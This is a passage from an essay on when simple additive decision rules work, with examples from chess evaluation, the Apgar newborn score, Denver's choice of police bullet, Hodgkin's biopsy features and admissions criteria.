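Chess falls between the two. Shannon's count of material is a formula of the kind that Dawes describes, and an extra piece usually helps. But in the fortress from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, the extra material was worth nothing because the attacker could not break through. In Leela's missed mate, the result depended on whether one rook defended one square. Such exceptions are too common for a strong player to ignore, and writers of Go manuals failed when they tried to list the exceptions in their own game. For photographs, even the basic formula fails, because a single pixel has no consistent meaning that a weight could capture.

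A rule can stay short when its intermediate results summarise everything that matters so far. In 1953 the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published a score for newborns that gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The five signs have 243 combinations, but the nurse or doctor only has to keep a running total between 0 and 10.

Intermediate results can also help people settle a dispute. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping an attacker, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated what a bullet should do from what each bullet does. Policymakers named three criteria: stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the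 criteria, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet that scored best stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

In Denver the weights mattered little, partly because only eight bullets were worth considering. For every other bullet, one of these eight was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on at least one.

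Feedback on each part of a judgment can show which parts are wrong. Researchers could compare each feature that doctors recorded in the Hodgkin's biopsies with how long the patients lived, and drop the features that didn't predict survival. The doctors' overall rating didn't show what had gone wrong. Ought's judges rated separate claims about a film review, but they had no outcome to compare any single step with.

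Sometimes nobody can measure the outcome. Dawes considers admitting students according to their eventual professional fulfilment, which nobody has defined precisely and which would take at least 20 years to observe. He would add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation with equal weights, assuming that higher values of each go with greater fulfilment. An admissions committee could read and dispute this rule, but it would have no results to show that the rule was better than its own judgment.
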